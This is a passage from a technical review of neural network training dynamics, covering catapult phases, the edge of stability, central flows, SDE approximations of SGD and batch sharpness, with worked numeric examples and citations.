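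ReLU networks also trained at rates well above 4/λ₀, with a limit consistently around 12/λ₀, while the limit for a network with the smooth activation function tanh stayed close to 4/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues suggested that ReLU might reduce curvature in a separate way. The quadratic model of Zhu and colleagues is consistent with that suggestion, because its set of active neurons is fixed at the start and its limit is 4/λ₀.

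The figure of 12 is not universal. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, measured sharpness directly from the Hessian and found limits of about 17/λ₀ and 48/λ₀ in two convolutional ReLU networks of different depth and width.

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested whether the catapult phase improves generalization by training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 12,000 steps at a range of learning rates. For this network, 2/λ₀ was about 0.14 and 12/λ₀ about 0.84. Test accuracy peaked just below 12/λ₀ and dropped sharply beyond it. Because an equal number of steps favors large rates, the researchers repeated the comparison at equal flow time. They also finished every run with 4,800 steps at a rate of 0.035 to equalize the gradient noise at the end. The best accuracy still came from a rate above 2/λ₀, although smaller rates fitted the training data better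 at equal flow time.

In a smaller convolutional network, by contrast, large rates were clearly better only when the number of steps was fixed. At equal flow time, accuracy was flat up to the limit and did not correlate with λ, so the advantage probably came from faster progress.

The test with the fewest confounding factors used 512 handwritten digits and full-batch gradient descent, so there was no gradient noise. Training continued until the network classified every example correctly or the flow time reached 700,000. Test accuracy was again highest at a learning rate near 12/λ₀. But the researchers chose a small training set to accentuate the difference, and their comparisons generally used a single random initialization.

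They also linearized this network after 10 steps, when the catapult was over. This version matched the full network's accuracy at learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, whereas a version linearized at the start could not train above 2/λ₀. Between these two rates, the catapult seems to move the network to a new starting point with a different kernel, and training from there is lazy again.

### Logistic loss

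The theory above uses squared loss, but most classifiers train on logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy. The curvature of these losses depends on the network's outputs and is close to zero for examples the network classifies correctly with high confidence.

If a flat boundary can separate the two classes, a linear classifier can always reduce the loss further by scaling up its weights, and the curvature tends to zero as it does so. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) describes earlier results showing that gradient descent in this case converges at any constant learning rate, although it may oscillate at first.

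Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) illustrate the mechanism in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* using the loss e^(−x)y². Each step multiplies y by 1 − 2ηe^(−x) and adds ηe^(−x)y² to x. If x starts below log η, y oscillates and grows in magnitude. This growth makes x rise faster, which lowers the curvature until y shrinks, the same feedback as in a catapult. In actual classification losses, x also drifts upwards without oscillation, so the oscillation speeds up the fall in curvature but isn't its only cause.

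If no linear boundary separates the classes, the best linear classifier has finite weights and a fixed curvature λ, so gradient descent has no flatter solution to move to. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can then end in a permanent cycle even below the stability threshold of 2/λ. With one parameter, any learning rate below 1/λ converges from every starting point, but for every rate between 1/λ and 2/λ there is a dataset that produces a stable cycle.

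A second layer provides flatter solutions. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves that a two-layer linear network has a catapult phase under logistic loss when the data consist of two identical inputs with opposite labels. The best output for these data is zero, as in the model of Lewkowycz and colleagues, and many combinations of weights produce it.

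Huang and colleagues also trained linear networks to tell cars from dogs in CIFAR-10. At equal flow time, catapult rates gave worse test accuracy than small ones. Catapult rates gave the best accuracy only when the researchers lowered the learning rate at the end of training.

*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) studies catapults in a nonlinear network with two ReLU neurons. The network learns to classify three points on a line, with the middle one in a different class from the other two. The paper proves that, from a range of starting points, any sufficiently large learning rate causes a loss spike of order η and then an exponentially small loss, all within two to five updates. Other paths end in a region where the weights feeding the neurons get no gradient, and the loss never falls below about 1.9.

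Larger networks show catapults under cross-entropy too. Kalra and Barkeshli found that the loss began to spike at learning rates of about 4/λ₀ or above, compared with about 2/λ₀ for wide networks on squared loss.

Networks also tolerate large steps for reasons other than catapults. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, showed that under the standard parameterization, the largest stable rate for the two-layer linear model on squared loss shrinks as 1/n with width n, even allowing for catapults. In practice, however, the best rates often shrink more slowly, at around 1/√n.

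Haas and colleagues trace the difference to cross-entropy loss, whose gradient depends on predicted probabilities that stay between 0 and 1 however large the outputs become. If the learning rate shrinks with network width n at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, the outputs grow without limit as the network gets wider, but the loss and gradients remain stable. With squared loss, the gradient grows with the output error and training breaks down.

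### When mini-batches cause spikes

Full-batch training of the two-layer model typically produces one large spike, while SGD can produce many. *Catapults in SGD* (2023) found that such spikes in five-layer networks occur mainly in the directions with the largest kernel eigenvalues.

Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out when they occur in the two-layer linear model. Their examples have different inputs s, all with target 0, and each SGD step uses one example drawn at random. While the output is small, a step on input s multiplies it by 1 − ηλs². The size of the output therefore depends on a product of random factors, and the average change in its logarithm per step is

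G = Σᵢ pᵢ log|1 − ηλsᵢ²|

where pᵢ is the probability of drawing example i. If ηλ₀s² is below 2 for every example, no factor exceeds 1 in size and there can be no spike. If its largest value is between 2 and 4, the sign of G decides. When G is positive, a large spike is almost certain in a wide network. When G is negative, the output usually shrinks, but an unlucky run of draws can still cause a spike.

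A full-batch step uses the average of s² instead, so the two methods can disagree in either direction, as two of Gess and Heydecker's examples show:

| | Inputs 1 (60%) and 3 (40%), ηλ₀ = 0.4 | Inputs 3.74 (60%) and 5.92 (40%), ηλ₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch multiplier | −0.68 | −1.24 |
| Full-batch result | converges without a spike | catapult |
| SGD multipliers | 0.6 and −2.6 | −0.40 and −2.50 |
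| Typical change in output size over 10 SGD steps | × 2.1 | × 0.16 |
| SGD result | spike almost certain | spike possible but not guaranteed |

When G is negative, the probability of a large spike falls only as a power of the width, so it can remain substantial in very wide networks. In an example with inputs of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 and a width of 10¹², the probability is roughly 0.5% at ηλ₀ = 2.60, 24% at 3.14 and 1% at 3.95. It is low again at 3.95 because a step on the smallest input multiplies the output by only about 0.01, which removes most of the growth from earlier steps.

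Gess and Heydecker also proved that the chance of curvature falling substantially in this model without a large spike is exponentially small. These results assume batches of one example, one-dimensional inputs, and targets that a single solution fits perfectly, and the extension to ReLU requires a special initialization. They do not establish what causes the loss spikes in large pretraining runs, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists whether those spikes are catapults as an open problem.

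## Training at the edge of stability

Training can become unstable even when the learning rate is small enough to avoid a catapult at the start, because curvature usually rises as a network learns. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues showed that under full-batch gradient descent the sharpness typically rises to the stability threshold of 2/η and then stays close to it while the loss falls unevenly. They named this second phase the edge of stability. Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise, so these runs depart from gradient flow only because of the step size.

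### Rising sharpness and where it stops

Cohen and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons, trained with squared loss on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 2/600, the threshold is 600. The sharpness dipped briefly and then rose steadily for the rest of training, but the network classified 99% of the images correctly before the sharpness reached the threshold. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

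At a learning rate of 0.01 the threshold is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The parameters then began to jump from side to side along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, as they would on a quadratic. For about 200 steps these jumps were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling. The loss then spiked, but the run did not diverge. The loss came back down and continued to fall overall, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed around 200.

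The same pattern appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, with squared loss and cross-entropy. It also appeared in deep linear networks, in a Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained on text, and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. With Polyak momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the higher threshold for that method. With mini-batches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value.

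An experiment by Cohen and colleagues clearly shows that the learning rate sets the limit on sharpness. They trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

Avoiding the edge can take many more training steps. The image classifier whose sharpness peaked at 2,227.6 under gradient flow would need at least 16,622 steps at a learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout, compared with 329 at a rate of 0.16. Lowering the rate as the sharpness rises doesn't help much. Cohen and colleagues set it to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which makes the loss fall at every step, but a fixed rate of 1 divided by the initial sharpness easily outperformed this adaptive rate.

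### How oscillation lowers sharpness

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why training at the edge of stability does not diverge. The explanation expands the loss to the cubic term, which comes from its third derivatives. A quadratic approximation has constant curvature, so it cannot show how the oscillation changes the sharpness.

Write S for the sharpness, u for the sharpest direction and x for the distance the parameters have moved along u from a reference point θ. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

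∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary slope. The second changes sign with x and causes the jumps from side to side. In the third term, ∇S is the direction in which sharpness increases fastest, and x² is positive on both sides of the reference point. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each step during the oscillation also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. This effect grows with the square of the oscillation's size.

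Now let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Let α = ⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩ be the rate at which gradient flow would raise the sharpness, and let β = ‖∇S‖². Damian and colleagues derive these approximate updates:

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

They produce a cycle with four stages:

1. While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, y is positive and the oscillation grows exponentially.
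3. When the size of x exceeds √(2α/β), the push towards lower sharpness outweighs the rise, and the sharpness starts to fall.
4. The oscillation is still large when the sharpness gets back to 2/η, so the sharpness drops below the threshold. The oscillation then shrinks, and the sharpness can rise again.

Damian and colleagues call this feedback self-stabilization. If x changes slowly apart from its sign, the equations match a classic model of predator and prey populations, and a conserved quantity gives the size of each cycle. Take α = 0.3, β = 60 and η = 0.02, so the threshold is 100 and the two forces balance at an oscillation of √(0.6/60) = 0.1:

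| Oscillation when sharpness first reaches 100 | Largest oscillation in the cycle | Range of sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.34 | 98.4 to 101.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 99.0 to 101.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 99.6 to 100.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | stays at 100 |

A small initial oscillation takes longer to grow, so the sharpness rises further in the meantime. Small cycles around the balance point last 2π/√(2α), or about 8 units of flow time, roughly 400 steps at this learning rate.

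Damian and colleagues also proved that gradient descent stays close to a constrained version of itself, which adjusts the parameters after each step to keep the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof assumes that only one eigenvalue reaches the threshold, that the loss keeps pushing the sharpness up, and that its higher derivatives are well behaved. It covers on the order of 1/(η√α) steps. One cycle takes a similar number, so the guarantee holds for a limited number of cycles, not a whole training run.

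The predictions stayed accurate throughout training in experiments with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small Transformer, all trained with squared loss. Some other runs, especially those with logistic loss, violated the assumption about higher derivatives and required a more general version of the equations. The behaviour also became much more erratic once several eigenvalues had reached the threshold.

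### The central flow

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this complexity by predicting only the time-averaged path, using a differential equation called a central flow.

For one unstable direction, the derivation starts from the same expansion of the gradient, with θ now standing for the averaged parameters. The displacement x is positive about as often as it is negative, so it averages to zero and the term xSu drops out. But x² does not average to zero. Writing σ² for its average, which is the variance of the oscillation, the averaged gradient is ∇L + ½σ²∇S. In flow time, the averaged parameters therefore follow

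dθ/dτ = −∇L − ½σ²∇S

The value of σ² is still unknown at this point. The chain rule gives the rate at which the sharpness changes along this path:

dS/dτ = ⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩ − ½σ²‖∇S‖²

In experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η, so Cohen and colleagues set this rate to zero and solve for the variance:

σ² = 2⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

With the numbers used above, ⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩ = 0.3 and ‖∇S‖² = 60, so σ² = 0.6/60 = 0.01. The typical oscillation size is 0.1, the same as the balance point of the self-stabilization cycle. If gradient flow would lower the sharpness, the formula gives a negative variance, so σ² is zero instead and the central flow follows gradient flow away from the edge.

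Substituting the formula for σ² into the flow removes the part of the downhill direction that would raise the sharpness, which slows training a little per unit of flow time. If the squared length of the gradient is 0.01, gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate of 0.01, while the central flow lowers it at 0.01 − 0.3²/60 = 0.0085. The loss along the central flow never rises. The short rises in a real loss curve come from the oscillation, which adds σ²/η to the loss on average, or 0.5 in this example at η = 0.02.

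The learning rate thus sets both how fast training moves along the averaged path and the highest sharpness the path can reach. Doubling the rate from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers that limit from 100 to 50, which can lead training to a different solution. This doesn't establish whether the flatter solution does better on test data.

When several eigenvalues reach the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces σ². The central flow requires that no eigenvalue rise above 2/η, that the oscillation stay within the directions at the threshold, and that the matrix be a valid covariance. These conditions determine the matrix uniquely.

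### Where central flows succeed and fail

Cohen and colleagues tested central flows on six architectures. A convolutional network, a residual network and a vision Transformer learned a subset of CIFAR-10, and three sequence models learned to sort synthetic data. In each test, gradient descent and the central flow started from the same parameters.

In the vision Transformer, trained at a learning rate of 0.01, one eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps and a second after about 3,600. The central flow stayed close to gradient descent throughout, while gradient flow kept drifting further away. The central flow also accurately predicted the variances when the network was oscillating in three directions at once, although the individual movements looked erratic. Across the experiments, it generally predicted the averaged loss curve and the network's outputs.

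This is strong evidence for the averaging argument, because the derivation has no constants to fit and doesn't rely on the loss coming from a neural network. But the sharpness limit comes from observation, so the central flow doesn't independently explain why training stays near the threshold.

The central flow's predictions get worse as the learning rate increases. At very large rates, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which never happens in the central flow. Very large spikes can also make real training depart from the predicted path, and sometimes the expansion leaves out terms that matter. Both problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss, and Cohen and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this. The predictions also became less accurate when they gradually replaced a smooth activation function with ReLU, whose slope changes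 abruptly at zero.

The central flow experiments used only small networks because calculating the flow takes so much computation. The method covers some adaptive optimizers, but not momentum or mini-batches.

### A valley with three timescales

The averaging argument assumes that the oscillation is much faster than the rest of training. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) identifies a setting in which this becomes exact. The loss has the form g + εh, where the lowest points of g form a valley, ε is small, and εh adds a gentle slope along the valley floor.

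Gradient descent on such a loss has three timescales. The parameters cross the valley at every step, each sharpness cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and travel along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε. With ε = 0.0001, these are about 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε goes to zero, the cycles and the side-to-side jumps become small compared with the movement along the valley, leaving the central flow.

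Berthier's derivation matches terms of the same size in ε but does not bound the terms it leaves out, so it is not a rigorous proof. It also assumes that the sharpness along the limiting path never exceeds 2/η. A two-parameter example shows how this assumption can fail. When no force pushes the parameters across the valley, the oscillation shrinks almost to nothing during the stable phase. The sharpness then rises far above 2/η before the oscillation is large enough to oppose the rise, and the eventual correction is so large that training diverges. Berthier conjectures that the central flow is accurate only if something disturbs the parameters across the valley, such as noise or a slight sideways slope.

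The analysis also helps explain why training becomes more erratic when a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold. With one unstable direction, the oscillation can settle at the size that balances progressive sharpening. With two, balancing it generally requires independent movement in both directions, but the parameters oscillate along a single line at any moment, so the line and the size of the oscillation must keep changing to give the right average. Berthier observed this in a network with two hidden layers, where the swings in sharpness died down while one eigenvalue was at the threshold, then grew and persisted when a second reached it.

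With one unstable direction, the theory allows the swings to grow or shrink, depending on the shape of the valley. Neural networks always seem to have valleys in which the swings shrink, but nobody yet knows why their valleys have this shape.

### Edge Flow and the first loss spike

A central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, so it leaves out the first overshoot and the cycles that follow. *Edge Flow* is a 2026 model that keeps them. It follows the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size x, each with its own differential equation. The centre moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, and the direction turns towards the sharpest one. The size obeys

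dx/dτ = (S − 2/η)x

The oscillation therefore grows while the sharpness at the centre is above the threshold and shrinks while it is below. The limit on sharpness follows from these equations and does not have to be imposed. The model also takes much less compute to run than a central flow, since its simplest version needs only about three times as much as gradient descent.

The experiments in *Edge Flow* cover four architectures and two losses on small subsets of CIFAR-10. In a convolutional network, Edge Flow and the central flow both stayed close to gradient descent, but only Edge Flow reproduced the initial overshoot in sharpness and the shrinking swings after it. Edge Flow was less accurate about the timing of the swings, which depends on how finely the equations are solved and on the minimum oscillation the model must assume.

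Raising that minimum in a small network reduced both the overshoot and the first loss spike, as the self-stabilization equations predict. Computing the centre's movement in eight smaller steps also suppressed the spike, even though the threshold was still 2/η and the sharpness went through the same cycles. This suggests that the spike occurs because a full-sized step follows the centre's sharp turn poorly. But these were changes to the model, and nobody has shown that similar changes would prevent spikes in large training runs. The model assumes a smooth loss, full batches and a single direction of oscillation, and has no rigorous error bound yet.

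### Proofs of convergence at the edge

Rigorous proofs that gradient descent converges from the edge exist for much simpler models. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, considers losses of the form l(w₁w₂), where l is a smooth function and the output z is the product of two weights. The central condition is that the following quantity, calculated from the derivatives of l at its minimum, is positive:

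3(l‴)² − l″l⁗

When this condition holds and gradient descent acts on z directly, a learning rate slightly above the stability threshold makes z settle into a permanent cycle between two values. With two weights, the output behaves almost as if its learning rate were η(w₁² + w₂²). The cycle slowly reduces w₁² + w₂², which moves training to a flatter solution, and the two values move closer together until the cycle disappears and training converges.

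The proof assumes that the learning rate is sufficiently small and that training starts close to a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η. If the initial sharpness is not too close to 2/η, the theorem also predicts the final sharpness. For l(z) = (z² − 1)², the second, third and fourth derivatives at z = 1 are 8, 24 and 24, and the final sharpness is approximately 2/η − 8η. At η = 0.01, training ends at a sharpness of about 199.92, just under the threshold of 200.

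For ordinary squared loss, (z − a)², the quantity is zero, so the theorem does not apply, and training can end with a sharpness far below 2/η, as in the catapult model. The condition holds for squared loss with more layers, such as (zⁿ − a)² with n of at least 2 and positive a. It also holds for binary cross-entropy with soft labels, which give each class a probability between 0 and 1, so the loss can have a finite minimum. Several earlier proofs are special cases of the theorem, including some that required the loss to be symmetric around its minimum.

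Gan measured a many-parameter version of the quantity in a tanh network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. It was large and positive while the sharpness hovered around the threshold. This result is consistent with the theory but doesn't extend the proof to real networks. The proof also assumes that training starts near the edge of stability, so it doesn't explain how training gets there.

### Why does sharpness rise?

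All the explanations of self-stabilization above take progressive sharpening as given. The loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)², with both weights starting at 0.1, shows one way it can arise. Under gradient flow, the weights stay equal and grow to 1, while the sharpness first falls from 0.99 to 0.5, then rises to 2. The weights have to grow to fit the target, and a larger weight in one layer makes the output more sensitive to changes in the other.

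A linearized network has no such effect, because its sensitivity to each parameter is fixed. This fits Cohen and colleagues' 2021 finding that progressive sharpening was weaker in wider networks. They also found it was weaker in shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, whose curvature shrinks as the network grows more confident, the sharpness typically drops near the end of training. The largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel keeps rising, so the drop comes from the loss function, not from the network becoming less sensitive to its parameters.

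The two-weight example does not explain why sharpness increases about 350-fold in a standard image classifier. Damian and colleagues cite a proof of progressive sharpening in a two-layer network as partial progress but leave the general cause open.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, claims to explain why gradient descent must reach 2/η from any starting point. The argument begins with an exact version of the descent lemma for the change in loss over one step. Write d for the step and r for the curvature in its direction, averaged along the step with more weight near the start:

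change in loss = −½‖d‖²(2/η − r)

Unlike the lemma, this also shows that the loss must rise when r is above 2/η. Adding up all the steps in a run gives

average r = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss) / (sum of squared step lengths)

where longer steps count for more in the average. If the loss has a lowest possible value and the sum of squared step lengths grows without limit, the last term cannot stay above any fixed positive amount. The run must then include steps with r as close to 2/η as we like, or above it. At some point along each of these steps, the sharpness is at least as large as r.

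The condition on step lengths is necessary. Suppose η = 0.01, so the threshold is 200, and the loss falls by 2 to its lowest possible value. In smooth small-step training, each step lowers the loss by about ‖d‖²/η, so the squared lengths add up to only about 0.02. The formula then guarantees an average curvature of only about 200 − 4/0.02 = 0, which is uninformative. If the parameters instead jump between points 0.1 either side of a centre, each step adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum. After 1,000 such steps the sum is 40, and the formula guarantees an average curvature of about 199.9.

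Litman's theorem shows that if a run keeps oscillating without diverging, its average curvature must be close to 2/η. It does not explain why the curvature should rise enough to cause oscillation in a run that starts smoothly. On a quadratic with a stable learning rate, for example, the steps shrink, their squared lengths have a finite sum, and the curvature never changes. Litman also notes that the theorem does not predict how long training stays near the threshold or how the loss falls during that time.

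In their work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues still describe progressive sharpening as "theoretically unexplained." Their equations use only the shape of the loss, so the equations can be used to predict what happens once the sharpness reaches 2/η, but not to identify which layers of a network make it rise.

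## What random mini-batches add

Most networks train on random mini-batches. In this setting, a larger learning rate η amplifies the gradient noise as well as lowering the curvature threshold for stability, 2/η, as it does with full batches. Over one unit of flow time, the noise builds up a variance of ησ²/B, where B is the batch size and σ² is the variance of single-example gradients in a given direction. The noise thus depends roughly on the learning rate divided by the batch size, while instability depends on the learning rate multiplied by the curvature. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the noise unchanged but halves the threshold.

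### The SDE model and the linear scaling rule

The standard way to add noise to gradient flow is a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dθ = −∇L(θ) dτ + √(η/B) Σ^(1/2) dW

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of single-example gradients and W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that such equations approximate SGD in a weak sense, meaning they match averages over many runs, not the path of any single run.

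The learning rate and batch size appear in this equation only as the ratio η/B. This suggests the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch size is multiplied by k. Each pass through the data then has k times fewer steps, each k times longer, so it covers the same flow time. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) uses the same method to derive a square-root rule for adaptive optimizers.

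Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, tested the linear rule by training ResNet-50 for 90 passes through ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million labelled photographs:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (× √32) | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (× 32) | 23.74% |
| 16,384 | 6.4 (× 64) | 24.79% |

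The rule worked for batch sizes up to about 8,000 if the learning rate rose gradually over the first five passes through the training data. Without this warmup, the error at a batch size of 8,192 was 24.84%.

These results are weak evidence that the noise level itself matters. The run with the unchanged learning rate covered only 1/32 of the baseline's flow time, which could explain its high error. Goyal and colleagues' informal argument for the rule also does not involve noise. They reason that if the gradient barely changes over k small steps, one step k times as long has nearly the same effect.

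### Where the SDE fails

Take the loss ½θ², which has curvature 1, and add independent noise of variance 1 to every gradient. Each SGD step multiplies θ by 1 − η and adds noise of variance η². Once the variance V of θ stops changing, it satisfies

V = (1 − η)²V + η², so V = η/(2 − η)

The SDE gives η/2 instead. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives the exact result for any number of parameters, with and without momentum.

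| Learning rate η | Exact variance | SDE variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.95 |

At η = 1.9, each step multiplies the existing error by −0.9, so old noise takes many steps to die out. The exact variance goes to infinity as η approaches 2, but the SDE's variance stays finite at every learning rate, so the SDE has no edge of stability.

The linear scaling rule breaks down on this loss for the same reason. If we keep η/B at 0.1, the SDE gives a variance of 0.05 for every batch size, but the exact variance rises from 0.053 at η = 0.1 and B = 1 to 0.1 at η = 1 and B = 10, and to 1 at η = 1.9 and B = 19. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) likewise derives the rule only for learning rates far below a critical value. The rule can also fail at very small batch sizes. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*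 (2021) shows that the exact variance in linear regression contains a term in 1/B² that scaling the learning rate in proportion to B does not cancel.

Checking the SDE directly is hard in a real network, because simulating it requires the full gradient and its covariance at a huge number of tiny steps. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a method that needs less computation. They divide the learning rate by a number l and combine two random batches to multiply the noise variance by l. This leaves the SDE unchanged. With l = 1 the method is ordinary SGD, and it approaches the SDE as l grows.

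Experiments with a residual network on CIFAR-10 used values of l from 1 to 32. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the accuracy curves nearly coincided, so the SDE described SGD well. With a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, the curves for large l converged to a different path from SGD's.

Li and colleagues had predicted this failure. The average squared length of an SGD step is η² times the sum of the full gradient's squared length and the total noise variance. The SDE keeps only the noise variance. They prove that, in networks with normalization layers, the SDE fails if the squared gradient is too large relative to the noise once training has levelled off. Large batches make this more likely because averaging over more examples reduces the noise.

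### Why random batches tighten the stability limit

Random mini-batches add noise to the gradient and change the curvature from step to step. The changing curvature lowers the stability threshold, but noise alone does not move it. In the example above, the variance becomes infinite at η = 2 however strong the noise is.

Suppose there are two equally likely examples, with losses of 0 and θ², so their curvatures are 0 and 2. The mean curvature is 1, and full-batch gradient descent is stable for η below 2. With batches of one example, each step multiplies θ by either 1 or 1 − 2η. The average of θ² shrinks only if

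½[1² + (1 − 2η)²] < 1

which requires η below 1. At η = 1.2, for instance, the full-batch multiplier is −0.2, so full-batch training converges quickly. The SGD multipliers are 1 and −1.4, and θ² grows by 48% per step on average. Both examples have zero gradient at θ = 0, so there is no gradient noise at the solution to blame for this.

More generally, if the batch curvature has mean λ and variance v, mean-square stability requires

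η < 2λ/(λ² + v)

Larger batches reduce v. If we draw the examples independently, the limit in the two-example case rises from 1 for a single example to 1.6 for batches of 4 and 1.88 for batches of 16.

Mean-square stability is a strict criterion because a few extreme runs can dominate the average. *Stochastic learning flow* notes that typical runs can remain bounded at sharpness above the mean-square limit. In the two-example case, however, typical runs also grow once η exceeds 1, because both multipliers then have an absolute value of at least 1.

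### The edge of stochastic stability

Full-batch sharpness cannot capture this variation between batches. In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that SGD trains right at any known stability limit. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed a different measure of curvature, which they call Batch Sharpness:

(average of gᵀHg) ÷ (average of ‖g‖²)

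Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the same random batch, so the ratio measures each batch's curvature along its own step. Batches with larger gradients count for more. In the two-example case, the flat example has no gradient and contributes nothing, so Batch Sharpness is 2 while the full-batch sharpness is 1. Batch Sharpness reaches 2/η at η = 1, exactly where mean-square stability ends.

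Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer residual network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. Batch Sharpness rose and then hovered around 2/η at every batch size. Full-batch sharpness levelled off below 2/η, and the smaller the batch, the lower it settled. The batches with high curvature along their own gradients limit training, and averaging the Hessians over the whole dataset dilutes that curvature.

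A value near 2/η does not by itself show that curvature is limiting training. Suppose noise keeps SGD moving around a minimum, so the loss no longer falls on average. The expected decrease in loss from following the gradient, η‖∇L‖² per step, then equals the expected increase from curvature. If we measure that increase with the full-batch Hessian, the average of gᵀHg divided by ‖∇L‖² must be 2/η, even at a very small learning rate. Andreyev and Beneventano found that this ratio stayed near 2/η for most of training, including while sharpness was still rising freely.

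Once Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size in the middle of training caused a catapult, and Batch Sharpness then settled near the threshold again. The same changes made earlier in training caused no catapult. Full-batch sharpness was below both the old and new thresholds, so it could not have predicted the catapults. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch restarted progressive sharpening.

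The threshold is supported mainly by experiments, which covered only image classification with squared loss. The theory is weaker. On a quadratic, an average step lowers the loss on its own batch only if Batch Sharpness is below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano also state a theorem that SGD becomes unstable on a quadratic if Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin, but the theorem seems to need an extra condition. For example, if batches are equally likely to have curvature 100 or 300 and η = 0.0075, Batch Sharpness is 280 and 2/η is 267, yet the average squared distance from the minimum still shrinks by 19% per step.

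Another experiment compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. With Gaussian noise added to the gradient, the full-batch sharpness rose to about 2/η. It stayed well below 2/η only when the noise came from randomly reweighting the training examples, which also varies the Hessian. This fits the two-example case, in which varying curvature tightens the limit.

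The type of noise seems to matter less for accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and got 89.4% test accuracy with SGD, 89.3% with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, and 75.5% with no noise. If Gaussian noise leaves the sharpness at 2/η in their network too, lower sharpness cannot explain SGD's advantage over training without noise. But the two experiments used different networks, so they do not establish whether lower sharpness explains it.

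Momentum raises the curvature at which training settles when batches are large and lowers it when they are small. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measured a slightly different version of Batch Sharpness, which averages the ratio over batches. With large batches, the curvature settled near the full-batch threshold of 2(1 + m)/η, where m is the fraction of the previous update that momentum carries over. With small batches, it settled near 2(1 − m)/η. For m = 0.9 and η = 0.01, these values are 380 and 20, compared with 200 for plain SGD.

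They attribute this to momentum adding up the noise from many steps, so stability depends on an effective learning rate of η/(1 − m). With batches of 4, momentum of 0.9 at a learning rate of 0.001 gave about the same full-batch sharpness as plain SGD at 0.01, although the two runs followed different paths. Much practical training on CIFAR-10 uses batch sizes between these two extremes, where neither formula is accurate.

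### The stochastic sharpness gap

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, offer a formula for how far full-batch sharpness falls below 2/η. They add noise to the self-stabilization equations described earlier. As before, x is the displacement along the sharpest direction, y is the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η, α is the rate of progressive sharpening, and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. The average of x² now changes as follows:

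average x² → (1 + ηy)² × (average x²) + η²σ²/B

To cancel progressive sharpening, the average of x² must still equal 2α/β. Noise now supplies part of that oscillation, so the rest of the dynamics must shrink x slightly at each step, which requires y to be negative. Solving for a small y gives

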